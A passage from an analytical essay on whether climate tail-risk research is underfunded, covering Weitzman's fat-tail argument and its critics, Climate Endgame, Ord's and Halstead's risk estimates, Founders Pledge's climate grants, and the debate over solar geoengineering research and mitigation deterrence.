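| 5 °C | 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20 °C | 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | | 13.0 | Infinite |

Any limit removes the infinity. With a low limit, the reason to cut emissions is stronger under the thin-tailed distribution than under the fat-tailed one, because the thin-tailed distribution puts more probability on warming of 2 or 3 °C. Pindyck concludes that policymakers can learn little from a fat tail alone.

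But the table also supports Weitzman. Raising the limit beyond 10 °C barely changes the thin-tailed figure, but the fat-tailed one keeps rising. Weitzman (2009) made this his main defence in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, which answered an earlier version of Nordhaus's critique. He says anyone can remove the infinity, but the large number that replaces it depends on an arbitrary choice about where to cut off the tail.

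Pindyck also points out that climate change is not the only possible catastrophe. A society that would pay 10 percent of its income to avoid any one of 12 catastrophes can't pay 120 percent to avoid them all, so it has to pay less for each. Weitzman had already answered a similar objection from Nordhaus by saying that there are about half a dozen serious candidates and that each may well deserve its own estimate. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Pindyck's point about the budget.

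### What remains without the infinity

The critics accept much of the argument. Pindyck calls the possibility of an extreme outcome central to climate policy, and Nordhaus warns analysts to take great care to include tail events when uncertainty is deep. The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count when governments make decisions. If he is right, better data alone won't end the dispute.

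The theorem concerns how much to pay for a safer future, and most of that money could go to cutting emissions, so the case for tail work needs a further argument. Weitzman separately argues that more research on the most likely outcomes would yield little, and that researchers should concentrate on the bad tail and on ways to respond to it. He wants well-funded studies of geoengineering because cutting emissions works slowly. He cites estimates that about 35 percent of an added tonne of carbon dioxide is still in the air after 100 years and 20 percent after 1,000. If the world were heading for disaster, reflecting sunlight might be the only way to cool it quickly, although he warns that this has fat-tailed problems of its own.

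No finite amount of evidence makes the tail thin, but more research can still improve the decision if there is a fixed floor under consumption. Weitzman shows that, with such a floor, the expected value moves towards its true level as evidence accumulates.

The oceans warm very slowly, so if climate sensitivity is very high, its full effects arrive late. An economist who wrote a paper with Gerard Roe stresses, in a summary of it on the website Stand-Up Economist, that the importance of the fat tail depends on how warming, damage and economic growth unfold over time. A disaster several centuries away leaves more time to adapt, and anyone who discounts the future will pay less to prevent it.

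### Climate Endgame

Weitzman reasoned mostly from the limits of statistics. Kemp and colleagues ask how a catastrophe would actually come about. Their research agenda, *Climate Endgame*, has four questions:

- Could climate change drive mass extinctions?
- How could it cause death and illness on a massive scale?
- How vulnerable are societies to chains of crises that it sets off, such as wars, political instability and financial collapse?
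- How can researchers combine the answers, along with other global dangers, into an "integrated catastrophe assessment"?

Answering the first question requires studying states of the Earth far beyond 2100, including the thresholds past which ice sheets could not regrow. For the second, they single out famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by insects and other animals. For the third, they want to learn how changes in climate affected different kinds of past society, and where modern global networks for moving food and goods are fragile. For the fourth, they suggest adapting the kind of model researchers built to understand the 2007–2008 financial crisis, then running standard catastrophe scenarios through it to see where shortages appear or governments ban food exports. Most of this is modelling and desk research, which costs far less than ships or satellites.

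Kemp and colleagues call the topic "dangerously underexplored". Few studies put a number on the total harm from warming of 3 °C or more, they say, and few trace how one climate impact could trigger a larger crisis. Counts of the words in IPCC reports point the same way. They suggest several reasons:

- The Paris Agreement set targets of 1.5 and 2 °C, and research followed the targets.
- Climate scientists have a habit of erring "on the side of least drama" because they don't want to look alarmist.
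- The IPCC works by consensus, which can reinforce that caution.
- Studies of interacting risks are simply harder to do.

Complaints about caution are older than *Climate Endgame*. Spratt (2025), in *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?*, cites climate scientist James Hansen's 2007 paper *Scientific Reticence and Sea Level Rise*.

These reasons have different implications for a funder. If scientists study 1.5 °C because governments asked about 1.5 °C, then commissioning work on 4 °C should produce it. Partly for this reason, Kemp and colleagues want the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change, pointing out that its report on 1.5 °C set off a wave of research. A fear of looking alarmist is harder to fix with grants. And if the work is scarce because it is difficult, the scarcity is partly a sign of low solvability, as in the ageing example from 80,000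 Hours. In all of these cases, we can't infer from the gap what the missing studies would find. Incentives towards caution make published work more likely to understate the risk, but we can't tell from them by how much.

Kemp and colleagues also hope that research on climate catastrophe would strengthen public support for cutting emissions. In the 1980s, research on "nuclear winter", the cooling that smoke from a nuclear war would cause, strengthened public support for disarmament. Research on climate catastrophe could also help governments compare the dangers of solar geoengineering with those of extreme warming. The paper proposes a "tail risk treaty", under which countries would take on stronger commitments once warning signs of abrupt change appeared. Such a treaty would need reliable warning signs, which ARIA is paying to develop.

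### Five layers at 99 percent

*Climate Endgame* gives no probability of catastrophe. A few months later, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) gave an illustrative calculation in *Reply to Burgess et al*, a letter responding to critics. They say risk depends on at least five layers: human emissions, the Earth system's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each of these five layers has a 99 percent chance of a non-catastrophic outcome, and the layers are independent, the chance that all five turn out safely is 0.99 to the fifth power, or 95.1 percent, which leaves a 4.9 percent chance of catastrophe.

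The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough. That is doubtful, because the harm seems to depend on a sequence of failures across layers. High emissions do most of their harm through the warming and impacts that follow, and a fragile state may cope if harvests don't fail. The reaction layer comes closest to being enough by itself, since a nuclear war that began over a moderate food crisis could kill a quarter of humanity, but even that requires the food supply to have been disrupted first.

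The answer depends heavily on how many layers have to fail. In the table, each layer still has a 1 percent chance of failing.

| Catastrophe requires | Chance if layers are independent | Chance if layers always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Any one failure | 4.9% | 1% |
| At least two failures | 0.1% | 1% |
| All five failures | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |

Kemp and colleagues' 5 percent is close to the maximum under their own rule, in which the failure of any one layer is enough for catastrophe. They add that the layers are not independent, which makes the figure sound cautious. Under that rule, however, a tendency for layers to fail together lowers the chance of catastrophe, because the failures are concentrated in fewer possible futures. Linked failures raise the risk only when catastrophe requires several of them. The multiplication does work for linked layers if 99 percent is each layer's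 chance of holding given that the earlier ones have held. But a layer then counts as holding only if it doesn't bring about catastrophe even in combination with the others, which is much harder to estimate.

The letter gives no basis for the 99 percent figure and no period over which the failures might happen. The total risk would be 0.5 percent with 99.9 percent per layer, and 41 percent with 90 percent. Splitting the same risks into ten layers at 99 percent each would give nearly 10 percent instead of 5. The 5 percent figure is best left out of any budget calculation.

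The list of layers is more useful than the number because it shows that a global temperature forecast covers only the first two layers.

### Ord and the case for separate funding

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses a stricter threshold than Kemp and colleagues: existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover its long-term potential. He puts the chance that climate change causes one within the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. He finds it hard to see how even extreme warming would wipe out humanity, but he doesn't think anyone knows enough to rule it out. His estimate doesn't conflict with the 5 percent figure, because losing a quarter of the population would be horrifying but not necessarily an existential catastrophe.

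Ord argues that such a small probability still deserves attention because everyone who might ever live is at stake. He recommends research on runaway warming, on feedbacks from clouds and permafrost, on the upper end of climate sensitivity, and on concrete ways 5 to 20 °C of warming could threaten civilisation. He also supports research on geoengineering and how to govern it.

His reasoning supports prioritising the tail within climate spending, but not necessarily climate change over other causes. Ord estimates the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 and from artificial intelligence at about 1 in 10, both far above his figure for the climate. A donor who accepts those numbers and can fund anything may stop funding climate work altogether, as Pindyck's point about rival catastrophes would suggest. The argument is more persuasive to a donor or agency already committed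 to climate spending.

Renaissance Philanthropy's *Systemic Climate Risks are Underpriced and Underresearched* (2025) asks climate donors to put 1 to 2 percent of their budgets into research on systemic risks and rules for possible responses. It describes the money as an insurance premium that would protect everything else they fund, since a grant for drought-resistant crops may achieve little if the monsoon shifts. Its examples include tracking the cooling effect of sulphur pollution, testing emergency options for the Arctic, and building tools for decisions about catastrophic risk.

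The comparison with insurance is only partly right. A policyholder knows what the insurer will pay after a fire, whereas research on an emergency measure may find that the measure doesn't work. That finding would be useful, but it wouldn't protect any crops. Renaissance Philanthropy also promotes the programmes it lists, and it doesn't explain how it arrived at 1 to 2 percent.

### Attention and money

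Most of these writers give more evidence that the tail lacks attention than that it lacks money. Attention here means the share of studies, model runs and official reports that deal with the worst outcomes. Some of this work costs very little. Kemp and colleagues complain that modellers usually stop at 2100, and a team that already has a model could often run it further for the price of some computing time. Weitzman wanted economists to run many more simulations of the worst cases, which also mostly means using existing tools differently. By contrast, measuring the Atlantic's currents for another 20 years takes ships, instruments and a steady budget.

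On this view, an extra dollar for tail work would, at present funding levels, reduce expected harm more than an extra dollar for mainstream climate work. This doesn't imply that the world spends too much on cutting emissions. Weitzman thought fat tails justified deeper cuts, and Kemp and colleagues hope their research will help bring them about. It also doesn't imply that tail work should get a share of the budget equal to its share of the expected harm, because the allocation should depend on how much the next dollar can change. A funder who accepts everything in *Climate Endgame* could conclude that the field needs $20 million a year for modelling, or billions for ocean monitoring.

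Kemp and colleagues call further research funding "critical" but name no amount. Renaissance Philanthropy in effect gives one, 1 to 2 percent of climate philanthropy. That would be $150 million to $300 million of the roughly $15 billion a year that ClimateWorks' range implies. The amount is two to four times what solar geoengineering and ARIA's programme now receive from all sources, and the percentage is at least ten times the share that Martin and colleagues estimate donors give to extreme climate risks today. Weitzman's 83 percent can't justify the increase, because it is the price of removing a risk completely, which research alone does not do.

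## The view that cutting emissions is already spending on the tail

Some economists and climate donors think it is misleading to compare $75 million of tail work with $2 trillion of climate finance. Every tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air makes extreme warming a little less likely, whatever the funder intended. If only 1 percent of the $1,907 billion that went to mitigation in 2024 counted as spending on the tail, that would be $19 billion, about 250 times the $75 million.

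### How the chance of 6 °C depends on emissions

*Climate Shock*, a 2015 book by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, estimates how likely the world is to end up more than 6 °C warmer than before the Industrial Revolution if greenhouse gases settle at a given concentration. The concentration counts all the gases together, as the parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. The estimates use a lognormal probability curve for climate sensitivity, with its middle at about 2.6 °C and a long upper tail. The last column redoes the calculation with a lognormal curve fitted to the newer range in Hausfather's comparison, 2.0 to 5.1 °C.

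| Concentration | Middle estimate of eventual warming (2015) | Chance of more than 6 °C (2015) | Chance of more than 6 °C with the newer range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm | 1.8 °C | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 550 ppm | 2.5 °C | 3% | 1% |
| 700 ppm | 3.4 °C | 11% | 11% |
| 800 ppm | 3.9 °C | 17% | 22% |

In the 2015 figures, cutting the concentration by about a fifth, from 700 to 550 ppm, lowers the middle estimate of warming by about a quarter but the chance of exceeding 6 °C by almost three-quarters. Warming reaches 6 °C at 700 ppm if climate sensitivity is 4.5 °C, but at 550 ppm the sensitivity has to be 6.2 °C, which is much further out in the tail.

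The newer range strengthens the argument. Its curve has a thinner tail but a higher middle, and at 700 ppm the two changes cancel out. At 550 ppm the thinner tail matters more, so the same cut now removes about nine-tenths of the risk. The 450 ppm figure is not very reliable, because it depends on the shape of the curve far outside the range the evidence covers.

Wagner and Weitzman took 11 percent as the risk under the policies of their time. Halstead and Ackva (2021), in *Good news on climate change*, put it well below 1 percent. Part of the gap arises because the table gives the eventual warming if concentrations never fall, while Halstead and Ackva estimate warming by 2100. They point out that once emissions stop, the oceans take up some of the carbon dioxide, and the temperature stays roughly constant for a century. Most of the rest comes from lower expected emissions. Sarofim, Smith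 and colleagues (2024), in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, also find that the hottest paths are unlikely, with about a 0.5 percent chance that the extra heating in 2100 will exceed the level that gave RCP8.5 its name.

Mitigation spending accounts for only part of this improvement. The old high-emissions path assumed an enormous expansion of coal, and its total fossil fuel use exceeded some estimates of how much could ever be extracted. Dropping that assumption corrected the forecast but didn't reduce the actual risk. Solar power is better evidence that the spending worked. Halstead and Ackva cite 2,905 model projections, none of which had the investment cost of solar falling by more than 6 percent a year between 2010 and 2020. It fell by 15 percent a year, partly because governments such as Germany's subsidised panels when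 they were expensive. Halstead and Ackva don't separate the effect of spending from the correction to the forecast, so their before-and-after comparison can't show how much the spending reduced the risk.

### Mitigation as insurance

Like insurance, which pays out when people most need the money, cutting emissions prevents the most warming if the climate responds strongly to carbon. Warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon emitted, and the IPCC's likely range is 1.0 to 2.3 °C per trillion tonnes of carbon. The world emits about 10 billion tonnes a year, so avoiding ten years' worth would prevent 0.10 °C of warming at the low end of that range and 0.23 °C at the high end.

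Each fraction of a degree also does more harm in the hotter world. In the median model that Ackva and colleagues cite, damage grows eightfold when warming doubles from 3 to 6 °C. If damage follows that pattern, it grows with the cube of warming, and half a degree does about three times as much harm at 5 °C as at 3 °C. With the two effects combined, avoiding a tonne of emissions prevents about 12 times as much damage at the top of the IPCC's range as at the bottom (2.3 cubed).

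A calculation that uses only the middle estimate therefore undervalues emissions cuts. *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner, 2023) presents a carbon-pricing model that treats risk explicitly and finds economic support for the Paris Agreement's warming targets. On this view, protection against tail risks is one of the main benefits of cutting emissions.

Strictly speaking, mitigation is more like rewiring a house than insuring it, because it makes a fire less likely but does not pay for rebuilding.

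### Halstead's report

In his book-length report *Climate Change & Longtermism*, Halstead (2023) applies this reasoning to the worst cases. He assesses climate change as a threat to humanity's long-term future and asks where someone who wants to do the most good should put their next dollar.

Several of the dangers Halstead takes most seriously depend on very high concentrations of carbon dioxide. In some models, the loss of low cloud would add 8 °C of warming, but only once carbon dioxide passes 1,200 ppm and the world has already warmed by 5 °C. Halstead thinks hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die if this happened. But the air held about 415 ppm when he wrote, and he finds it hard to see a plausible path to 1,200. A runaway greenhouse, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable, would need at least 3,000 ppm, more than the recoverable fossil fuels could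 produce. If he is right, clean energy has already done more to reduce the risk of crossing the cloud threshold than research on clouds could.

Halstead's best guess is that climate change has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of indirectly causing an existential catastrophe, for instance by contributing to a war between great powers. He struggles to get the figure above 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's estimate for the next hundred years. He concludes that an extra dollar is more urgently needed for work on engineered viruses, advanced AI and nuclear war, because these problems receive so much less funding. He would still like governments and companies to spend more on the climate, and he helped set up the Climate Fund at Founders Pledge.

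Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 is much less well supported than his arguments about concentrations. He says "there is essentially no literature" on many of the considerations behind it, and he calls the indirect risks under-researched. Kemp and colleagues could cite that in support of their agenda. Halstead's answer is that anyone worried about a great-power war should work on relations between the United States and China, or between India and Pakistan, rather than on the climate. That argument counts equally against funding climate tail research and funding wind farms as ways to prevent war.

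### Reasoning back from the worst worlds

Johannes Ackva, who leads the climate work at Founders Pledge, wants donors to minimise climate damage and not simply emissions. Since an avoided tonne is worth more in a hotter world, he and his colleagues ask what must have gone wrong in such a world. Their 2021 guide gives four likely features of a world that reaches 4 °C:

- International climate diplomacy has broken down.
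- Wind, solar and electrification have fallen short of today's hopes.
- Emerging economies have grown rich by burning fossil fuels, as Europe and North America did.
- Possibly, growth has exploded, for example because of AI, without matching investment in clean energy.

An invented example in the guide shows why this matters for a budget. In the example, mainstream clean technologies are equally likely to succeed or fail, and the world is equally likely to head for 3 °C or 6 °C. The two outcomes are linked, with a 40 percent chance that the technologies fail and the world heads for 6 °C, but only a 10 percent chance that they fail and it heads for 3 °C. If the world is heading for 6 °C, there is therefore an 80 percent chance that the technologies have failed. If 6 °C does eight times as much damage as 3 °C, the scenarios in which the technologies fail account for 73 percent of the expected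 damage, even though the chance of failure is only 50 percent.

The guide therefore advises donors to favour work that would still help if solar and wind disappointed, even if they expect both to do well. It suggests advanced nuclear power, carbon capture and carbon removal, among other options. It also advises donors to combine bets that fail under different conditions, which it calls "robust diversification". For example, better technology achieves least where countries are stuck with new coal plants, so the guide pairs support for innovation with work to stop such plants being built.

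For this reason, Ackva and his colleagues look for neglected technologies and regions. They compare two ways of spending $10 million. One adds it to funding for renewables in developing countries, which had just received a pledge of about $500 million a year. The other promotes advanced nuclear power in emerging economies, which had almost no philanthropic funding and would be most useful if renewables stalled. They think the second does much more to reduce risk. They choose regions in a similar way. Sub-Saharan Africa produces about 1 percent of this century's emissions in their most optimistic scenario and 8 percent in their most pessimistic, so its energy choices help determine which scenario happens. The pessimistic scenario is SSP5-8.5, which modellers have since dropped, so the real difference is probably smaller.

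Ackva's later work weakens the link between this strategy and extreme warming. In a 2024 talk, *How philanthropy can drive systematic climate risk reduction*, he multiplied the likelihood of each level of warming by its damage and found that avoiding a tonne of emissions is worth most in worlds that warm by 2 to 3 °C. Hotter worlds are worse, but their low probability outweighs the extra damage. The worst worlds in the talk result mostly from political and economic failures: hostile governments, renewables that don't fully replace fossil fuels, and dirty growth in poor countries. The three uncertainties he plans around don't include high climate sensitivity or the collapse of an ocean current.

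The finding also depends on the damage curves. Halstead says even the best models that add up damage sector by sector leave out tipping points and conflict. Including them could move more of the expected damage into the hotter worlds. It could also add damage at 2 to 3 °C, if moderate warming can set off a crisis.

### What the Climate Fund pays for

The Founders Pledge Climate Fund granted $38.8 million in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing climate damage*, and plans to grant at least $40 million in 2026. Its four priorities for 2025 were innovation policy in the United States, innovation policy in the European Union, clean growth in emerging economies, and the "Ecoright", meaning right-of-centre groups that support climate action.

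The Ecoright received the most, through a single grant of $22.8 million to DEPLOY/US, which passes money on to such groups. The grant was 59 percent of the year's total. The reasoning is the same as for nuclear power. American climate policy is in most danger when Republicans hold power, which is also when groups that Republican lawmakers will listen to are most useful. In his 2024 talk, Ackva put the funding of these groups at $30 million, compared with more than $300 million for their progressive counterparts. The fund began supporting DEPLOY/US in November 2023, a year before Donald Trump won re-election.

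The smaller grants are also about policy or energy. The fund gave $2 million to the EFI Foundation, which documented how staff shortages at the US Department of Energy were holding up billions of dollars of clean energy funding. The fund also paid for advocacy to "repower" coal plants in Asia by replacing the coal with a low-carbon source of heat. Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years* (2026) describes similar work at Tsinghua University in China, which produces nearly a third of global emissions and receives less than 6 percent of climate philanthropy.

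Ackva, Yang and colleagues explain in *Robust to Risk* (2025) why so much of the money goes to politics. Societies spend about 200 times as much on climate action as philanthropists do, so a donor can achieve the most by influencing how governments spend. While public budgets were growing, the team concentrated on neglected technologies. Since late 2023 it has put more into defending climate policies and institutions.

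One fund that explicitly tries to protect against bad climate futures therefore spends almost as much as the world spent on solar geoengineering in an average year from 2021 to 2025. Counting this fund's spending as tail work would raise the $75 million by half. But its four priorities don't include research on climate sensitivity, monitoring of tipping points or planning for a food crisis.

### What emissions cuts leave undone

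Emissions cuts have to come early to work. If the world learned in 2060 that climate sensitivity was very high, stopping all emissions then would prevent further warming but leave the temperature roughly where it was. Even at the top of the IPCC's likely range, avoiding ten years of emissions at today's rate would prevent only about a quarter of a degree of warming.

Ackva and his colleagues can reply that this is a reason to cut now, and that they also support carbon removal, which could lower the concentration afterwards. But removal would be slow and expensive. Carbon180, an organisation they fund, successfully urged the US government to aim for a removal cost of $100 a tonne. At that price, removing one year's global emissions, about 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, would cost $3.6 trillion, well above all climate finance in 2024.

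Emissions cuts also give no warning of an approaching threshold. Ackva replies that donors have to act before the big uncertainties are resolved. That is a good argument when deciding whether to cut emissions more or less, because most plausible findings would favour cutting anyway, but it is weaker for decisions that depend on a particular threat, such as where to store food or whether to prepare for emergency cooling.

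The good news that Halstead and Ackva reported also came partly from research. Between the IPCC assessments of 2013–14 and 2021, the upper end of the range for climate sensitivity fell from 6 to 5 °C. Halstead and Ackva credit statistical methods that combine all the lines of evidence, not expensive climate models. Governments and donors learned something important about the tail from this research, apparently at low cost, even though the research itself did not reduce warming.

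Mitigation also does nothing to prepare people for a disaster that happens despite it. Halstead expects that a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa, with potentially dire humanitarian results. He reports a modelled chance of collapse of 1 to 5 percent at 4 °C of warming, which he thinks is probably too low. Lenton and colleagues see a risk of collapse even below 2 °C, where warming could stay if diplomacy and renewables both succeeded. An analysis that starts by assuming climate policy has failed would miss this case, though deeper emissions cuts would still make it less likely.

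Halstead would reduce vulnerability through economic development, since richer countries cope better with almost any shock. He expects average incomes to rise several-fold this century even with climate damage, but warns that climate change may leave many low- and middle-income countries worse off than they are today. Several of the countries most dependent on the monsoon are poor, and a plan for failed harvests could be worth having long before they develop.

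The hardest question for Founders Pledge is why its own test for neglect doesn't lead it to tail research. In its 2021 guide, it advises donors to complement what others fund and to look for ideas that seem speculative or remote. Research on the worst climate outcomes fits that description well. Founders Pledge says that avoiding a tonne of emissions through a given advocacy grant could cost anywhere from $0.001 to $10, but argues that donors only need to know whether the grant is better than an alternative such as planting trees. An ocean sensor doesn't directly avoid any emissions, so it can't be compared with other options by cost per tonne, even though the stated aim is to reduce damage.

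Influence over public spending is the best reason to prefer advocacy. A grant that shifts a small part of a government's energy budget can redirect far more money than the grant itself. But research can also influence public spending. Ackva, Yang and colleagues list the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C among the causes of the surge in climate attention from 2018 to 2022, during which the United States passed the largest climate law in its history.

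## The view that geoengineering research should stay small

Many critics of solar geoengineering think that more money for the field would do harm and that its budget should be small. This goes further than preferring to fund clean energy over tail research, as Founders Pledge does, since a donor can have that preference without opposing the research. If the critics are right, the field's small budget is not a reason to give it more, because neglect justifies more funding only when an extra dollar does some good.

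### What the non-use agreement would forbid

In January 2022, more than 60 climate scientists and governance scholars asked governments to rule out solar geoengineering on a planetary scale. More than 640 scholars now support their campaign, the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, in *Solar geoengineering* (2022), set out the academic case for it. Governments that signed would make five commitments:

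- Their funding agencies would not pay for developing the technology.
- They would ban outdoor experiments on their territory.
- They would grant no patents on it, or on supporting technology such as converted aircraft.
- They would not use it, even if someone else had developed it.
- They would oppose its acceptance as a policy option in international bodies, including in IPCC assessments.

The agreement would bind only its signatories, but Biermann and colleagues think that would be enough, because a broad coalition would show funders, universities and companies that the technology had no future. Imme Scholz, then deputy director of the German Development Institute, says research funders can also stop paying for such work. Campaign groups want the same result. Hands Off Mother Earth's *Solar Geoengineering Toolkit* (2025) calls the technology a "dangerous distraction" and objects to the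 growing number of outdoor experiments and funders.

The campaign's open letter, *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, says atmospheric and climate research as such could continue. Biermann and colleagues would judge projects largely by their stated aim. They would allow a study of how volcanic particles cool the Earth, but not a grant to develop a way of spraying similar particles. Computer modelling of the side effects of spraying is harder to classify. It develops no technology, but they also hope the agreement will reduce the incentive for further research. Governments that sign could therefore differ on whether to keep funding such modelling.

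### Control and sudden termination

Biermann and colleagues worry most about who would decide where to spray, who should compensate a country that was harmed, and how much to cool the planet and for how long. Every country would feel the effects, and the poorest would be the most exposed to a mistake. Fair control would therefore require the countries that own the technology to hand it over to an international body in which the most vulnerable nations held a collective veto.

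Those who want geoengineering research to stay small see no prospect of effective international control. The United Nations General Assembly cannot enforce its decisions, and each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against itself. In 2019 the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked a resolution that only called for the UN to assess geoengineering. Climate Analytics' *Solar radiation modification* goes further, arguing that no just and safe system of control is possible and that even discussing one makes the technology seem more normal.

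This argument also counts against the proposed ban, because a body too weak to control a country that wants to spray would also be too weak to enforce one. Spraying might be cheap enough for one country or a small group to do alone, as Biermann and colleagues themselves warn, and the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) also treats unilateral use as possible. An agreement could influence science agencies and foundations, which care about their reputations, but it would have much less influence on a government facing a deadly heatwave and an angry public.

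Supporters of geoengineering research conclude that ignorance is more dangerous than the research. Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, argue that opposing research raises the risks of both climate change and solar geoengineering. If one country started spraying, its neighbours would want to know how the particles might affect their rainfall.

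Critics also fear termination shock, the rapid warming that could follow if solar geoengineering stopped abruptly. *Solar Geoengineering Myths Debunked* (2023), a briefing from the non-use campaign, says the leading proposal would need hundreds of special aircraft flying continuously. The Royal Society thinks deployment might have to last for decades or even centuries. An abrupt stop while greenhouse gas concentrations were still high could raise temperatures by 1 to 2 °C within a couple of decades, according to a report summarised by the University of Exeter.

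The rebound would be smaller if the spraying had been offsetting less warming. In a 2018 paper, Parker and Irvine argued that simple precautions would make termination shock unlikely, provided a few powerful countries ran the system by agreement and kept spare equipment. But Biermann and colleagues consider a similar arrangement illegitimate. Giving vulnerable countries a veto would be fairer but would also make a sudden halt easier to cause.

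### From research to use

Research such as computer modeling doesn't itself cool the planet, so neither fear counts against it unless it makes the use of geoengineering more likely. Biermann and colleagues think it does. They describe a gradual "normalization", in which scientific assessments in a few rich countries become informal rules that poorer countries never agreed to. Institutions and companies may also develop an interest in keeping the option open.

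Advisers to the US president raised the idea of geoengineering in 1965, and nobody has used it on a planetary scale since. That is little evidence about what well-funded research would lead to, because for most of that time scientists observed what Gernot Wagner, who co-wrote *Climate Shock*, has called a self-imposed near-moratorium on research. The critics' best example of research drifting toward use is probably the for-profit company Stardust, since its investors presumably want a return. Supporters of public research can reply that a ban on public funding would leave more of the field to companies like Stardust.

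Research can also rule out an option by showing that it doesn't work. The open letter correctly states that the risks "can never be fully known", but governments rarely need to know a risk fully, and it would help to learn whether a given particle destroys ozone. The letter is more persuasive about regional weather. Releasing a few kilograms of dust from a balloon can show how the particles behave, but not what millions of tonnes would do to the Indian monsoon. Small outdoor tests are therefore less useful for answering the questions that would matter most in deciding whether to use geoengineering.

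### Evidence on mitigation deterrence

Mitigation deterrence is the only objection that would apply even if nobody ever deployed geoengineering. In Utrecht University's *Global coalition of leading scientists calls for International Non-Use Agreement*, Frank Biermann rejects the idea that research prepares a "Plan B" and says it will delay and derail climate policy. Researchers have tested the narrower claim that people who learn about solar geoengineering become less willing to support or pay for emissions cuts.

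Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave Germans €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets at €1 apiece. Some participants had first read about spraying particles into the stratosphere. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) ran a similar test on Americans, hiding its purpose among questions on other subjects. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, showed advertisements to about 340,000 Facebook users, working with a large US environmental group. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, had students play a game for real money in which groups of three tried to prevent a shared disaster.

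| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Comparison group | Group given the information or option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merk and colleagues | 658 Germans | Offsets bought, out of 10 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | 2,284 Americans | Gave to a climate charity | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | The same | Support for a carbon tax, from 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 3.71 |
| Merk and Wagner | About 38,000 liberal Facebook users | Signed up for the group's newsletter | 2.06% | 0.89% or 1.25%, depending on the wording |
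| Cherry and colleagues (2022) | 120 US students | Spent on prevention, out of 100 | 32.6 | 41.0 |

Only the newsletter result clearly points towards deterrence. The German result points the other way, but weakly. The difference between 4.0 and 4.6 offsets could be due to chance. It becomes statistically significant, at about 0.8 offsets, only after adjusting for other factors. Merk and colleagues measured some of these factors, such as how effective participants thought offsets were, after participants had read the text, and the text may have changed their answers.

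Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo provide better evidence of no effect. They had more participants, fixed their analysis in advance, and tested whether any effect was small enough to ignore, concluding that it was. Given their standard error, the share of people who donated could still have fallen by about 3 percentage points, which would be nearly a fifth of the donors. The dip in support for a carbon tax was also too small to distinguish from chance.

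In the students' game, players first chose how much to spend on preventing the disaster. In some sessions, they could then use a free technology that reduced the remaining damage. The highest level any player chose applied to the whole group, and too much was harmful. Spending on prevention started at about 48 units in both versions. In later rounds it averaged 33 without the technology and 41 with it, perhaps because players feared that someone else in the group would use too much. That fear was reasonable, since groups used about 25 percent more of the technology than was best for them. The experiment is evidence against mitigation deterrence, but it supports Biermann's worry about control.

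How solar geoengineering is described can affect public support for emissions cuts more than the information itself. SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement* (2024), a review of the research, reports that most studies of the public find no effect on average from learning about the technology. In an experiment it describes by Raimi and colleagues, support for emissions cuts fell only when the text called solar geoengineering a "great solution" that left little else to do. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (2021), Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues found that information about solar geoengineering increased support for a US carbon tax.

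### Compared with what?

Unlike most of the others, the newsletter experiment compared Facebook users who saw an advertisement about solar geoengineering with users who saw one about cutting emissions. Among liberals, even an advertisement that warned them not to be "distracted" by solar geoengineering drew fewer than half as many sign-ups as the plain message about emissions. Conservatives showed no clear difference. When Merk and Wagner asked similar users to "like" the group's page instead of signing up, the gap among liberals disappeared, and moderates responded better to the warning than to the plain message. The sign-up result therefore deserves little weight.

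Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo found a similar pattern, however. A third group in their study read about ordinary ways of cutting emissions. On a five-point scale, this group's intention to reduce their own emissions averaged 3.45, against 3.25 for people who had read about solar geoengineering and 3.29 for those who had read neither text. Reading about solar geoengineering did not discourage people, but reading about ordinary emissions cuts instead might have encouraged them. Intention was one of five measures, and Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo had not planned the comparison in advance.

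"Distraction" may describe the danger of geoengineering research better than "moral hazard". If newspapers and ministers have limited time for the climate, an hour spent on reflecting sunlight could replace an hour on heat pumps. So could an hour spent on any other climate topic, including adaptation.

### Governments and companies

*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions* reports a survey experiment on 2,509 Americans. Reading about spraying had no significant effect on their support for climate policy, and it made them less confident that technology could solve the problem without emissions cuts. In a discussion of the paper, the political scientist Olaf Corry (2025) accepts that result but denies that public opinion decides whether countries cut emissions, because ordinary citizens don't set carbon prices or plan oil fields. Critics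 similarly complained in *Solar Climate Intervention*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that Bodansky and Parker's review of the evidence gave too much weight to individuals.

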